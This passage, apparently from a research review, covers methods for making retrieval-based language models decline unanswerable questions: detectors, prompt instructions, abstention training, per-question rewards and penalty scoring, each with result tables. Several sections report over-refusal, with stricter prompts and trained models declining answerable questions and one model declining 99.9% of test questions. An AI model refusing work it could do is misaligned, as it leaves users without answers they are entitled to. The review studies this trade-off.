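| Perfect knowledge | 100% | 0% | 94.0% | 29.8% |

Even the best of these detectors achieved only about half the gain a perfect one would. The looser reranker may be the best compromise, since it more than tripled abstention without lowering accuracy.

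False alarms had little effect on Qwen3 8B's accuracy, perhaps because it answered only 30% of the questions correctly to begin with. They can lower a better model's accuracy more. On the questions that need several articles, the judge wrongly flagged 51.7% of Haiku's answerable questions, and Haiku's accuracy fell from 54.0% to 45.3%.

The paper concludes that the detector is the bottleneck for models that heed the message. That fits Qwen3 8B better than Haiku. On the Google questions, the looser reranker flagged 64.6% of the questions whose answers were hidden from Haiku, but Haiku's abstention rate rose only from 15.6% to 19.8%. Haiku averaged about four searches per question, so it may have received one such message among several ordinary sets of passages.

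A tool could check for invented names more simply by reporting whether any passage contains the name. This check would have flagged copper horse armor in the old Minecraft wiki. But it would also flag a misspelled real name and miss an invented disease that someone had published pages about.

### Instructions, examples and added documents

Developers who can't change the search tool can still change the prompt. Xie and colleagues tried three ways of doing so with six models that searched a fixed 2025 copy of Wikipedia:

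- An instruction stated that a question might be unanswerable and that the model could decline.
- Examples in the prompt demonstrated how to decline.
- In a self-assessment step, the model judged whether the question had an answer before trying to give one.

The table also includes their attempt to add documents explaining why the information was unavailable.

| Change | Accuracy on answerable questions | Abstention on unanswerable questions | Tokens per correct response |
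|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.4% | 50.2% | 733 |
| Instruction | 69.9% | 60.2% | 555 |
| Examples | 69.6% | 63.4% | 584 |
| Self-assessment | 69.9% | 61.5% | 664 |
| Added documents | 70.9% | 53.8% | 736 |

The three prompt changes raised abstention by 10 to 13 points, lowered accuracy by 1.5 to 1.8 points, and reduced computation. Adding documents raised abstention by only 3.6 points.

Whether the instruction is worth its cost depends on how many questions have no answer. Let u be that share, and suppose that both kinds of question count equally. The instruction then raises the overall score only if

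10.0 × u > 1.5 × (1 − u)

which requires u to be above about 0.13. If only one question in 100 has no answer, the assistant gives fewer good replies overall with the instruction than without it. The instruction would still be worthwhile if a fabricated answer did at least 15 times as much harm as a lost correct one, which is plausible for legal citations but not for trivia.

The instruction's effect also varied widely between models. In Qwen3 235B, abstention rose from 52.5% to 68.8% and accuracy rose slightly. In Llama 3.3 70B, abstention rose by about as much, but accuracy fell by 5.5 points. In o4-mini, abstention rose by only 3.3 points.

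A stricter prompt can make models decline too often. When Thakur and colleagues tried another test's prompt, which tells models to answer only from the supplied passages, the models declined many questions they should have answered.

### Training models to decline

Developers can also train a model to abstain. *Measuring and Enhancing Trustworthiness of LLMs in RAG through Grounded Attributions* (2024) introduced Trust-Align, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse replies. Trust-Align 3B, the small model from the Minecraft test, had an 89.3% abstention rate but attempted only 43.6% of the answerable questions.

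Ordinary models can come close to that abstention rate while declining far fewer answerable questions. With the same single round of retrieval and its reasoning turned off, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash abstained on 87.7% of the unanswerable questions and attempted 78.7% of the answerable ones. Gemma 4 31B abstained on 83.3% and attempted 95.7%. Both are probably far more capable than a 3-billion-parameter model, so the comparison doesn't show that the training was useless. But Thakur and colleagues found the same trade-off in all three specially trained models they tested. The training made them more cautious without making them clearly better than other models at telling answerable questions from unanswerable ones.

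The training that teaches a model to search could instead include a reward for declining to answer. Zhang, Fan and colleagues tried this in *To Answer or to Abstain* (2026), using a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model and a 2018 copy of Wikipedia. A correct answer earned 1 point, a wrong answer earned 0, and declining earned r points.

A fixed reward r for declining was hard to control. When the model had no prior practice in searching, an r of just 0.05 led it to decline 99.9% of the test questions and answer none correctly. The training method probably contributed, because it compares 16 attempts at the same question and rescales their rewards according to how much they vary. If 15 attempts are wrong and one declines, the rescaled reward for declining is the same whether r is 0.05 or 1.

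Zhang and colleagues therefore set a separate reward for each question, based on p, the share of attempts that an earlier version of the model got right:

r = 1 − p^γ

The exponent γ, called the "courage" factor, lies between 0 and 1, and a lower value reduces the reward for declining. With γ = 0.2, declining earns about 0.45 on a question the model gets right 5% of the time, but only 0.13 on one it gets right half the time. Answering earns p on average, where p is the model's chance of being right, so the model should answer when p is above about 0.25. A further adjustment lowers the reward if the model starts to decline too often during training.

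The next table gives results per 1,000 questions for models first trained on 5,000 examples of successful searches. The last column is a score calculated from the other columns by adding one point for each right answer and subtracting one for each wrong answer.

| Reward for declining | Right | Declined | Wrong | Right minus wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 552 | 12 | 436 | 116 |
| Fixed at 0.2 | 488 | 239 | 273 | 215 |
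| Fixed at 0.6 | 438 | 421 | 141 | 297 |
| Set per question, γ = 0.2 | 529 | 192 | 279 | 250 |
| Set per question, γ = 1 | 458 | 383 | 159 | 299 |

With the reward for declining set per question (γ = 0.2), the model gave 157 fewer wrong answers and only 23 fewer right ones than the model with no such reward. A fixed reward of 0.2 prevented about as many wrong answers, but the model also gave 64 fewer right ones. At more cautious settings, the per-question reward had almost no advantage over a fixed one.

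All the test questions have answers, so the results show that a model can learn to decline questions it would have got wrong, but not whether it would decline questions about invented things. Zhang and colleagues tried adding unanswerable questions to the training, without a special reward for declining, and got erratic results. When 30% of the training questions were unanswerable, a model without prior practice declined 52.2% of the test questions, while one with practice declined 1.8%.

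### Scoring that penalizes wrong answers

Developers are more likely to adopt such methods if the tests they use give credit for them. Scoring by accuracy alone would favor the model in the first row of the last table, but subtracting a point for each wrong answer would put it last.

*Why RAGs Hallucinate* (Do Rosario, Younes and Pires, 2026) applied a larger penalty for wrong answers to three commercial products that answer questions from a customer's documents. A correct answer earned 1 point, a wrong answer lost 4, and an abstention earned 0, so answering raised the expected score only when the answer was more than 80% likely to be correct. All three researchers work for CustomGPT.ai, which makes one of the products, but they published their logs so that others can check the results.

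They gave each product the same 1,000 documents, one collected for each of 1,000 factual questions. Eighteen of the documents turned out not to contain the answer. The researchers kept those questions to test what a product does when its documents lack the answer, and counted any answer to them as an error, even a correct one. They asked every question three times.

| Product | Accuracy | Declined | Answered when the documents lacked the answer | Score, penalty of 1 | Score, penalty of 4 | Score, penalty of 9 |
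|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 94.8% | 3.3% | 22.2% | 0.925 | 0.862 | 0.757 |
| Gemini | 96.8% | 0.2% | 98.1% | 0.916 | 0.793 | 0.588 |
| CustomGPT.ai | 86.6% | 11.1% | 16.7% | 0.840 | 0.767 | 0.645 |

Gemini had the highest accuracy but came second with penalties of 1 and 4, and last with a penalty of 9. It came last because the rule for the 18 questions doesn't count correct answers from memory as correct. Gemini answered in 53 of the 54 trials, and 33 of those answers were correct. If those 33 had counted, Gemini would have scored about 0.70 with a penalty of 9, ahead of CustomGPT.ai at about 0.67.

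The stricter rule makes sense for a company that wants answers only from its own contracts or medical records, where a model's memory is unlikely to help. It makes less sense for someone who asks a general assistant about a public fact.

Gemini's tendency to answer here doesn't show that it would describe anything a user names. The product runs on Gemini 3 Flash, which abstained on 71.3% of the unanswerable Minecraft questions when it had retrieved passages. The difference may be that those questions were about items too new for the model to have learned about in training, while it had evidently learned many of the facts in the 18 questions. The prompts also differed, which could account for some or all of the difference.

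CustomGPT.ai's results support the idea that a visible search failure helps a model decline. Excluding the 18 questions, it declined 289 times, and its search had returned no sources in 258 of those cases. It was not given the instruction to decline that the other two products received. The product runs on Claude Sonnet 4.6, which abstained on only 7.4% of the Google questions in Chandradevan and colleagues' test, even with the explanatory message. The questions were different, but the contrast suggests that the software and instructions around a model can strongly affect whether it declines.

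The test has only 18 such questions, and OpenAI answered just one more of them than CustomGPT.ai, so it can't distinguish the two. A larger set could use invented names, so that no correct answer could come from memory and nobody would have to decide how to score one.
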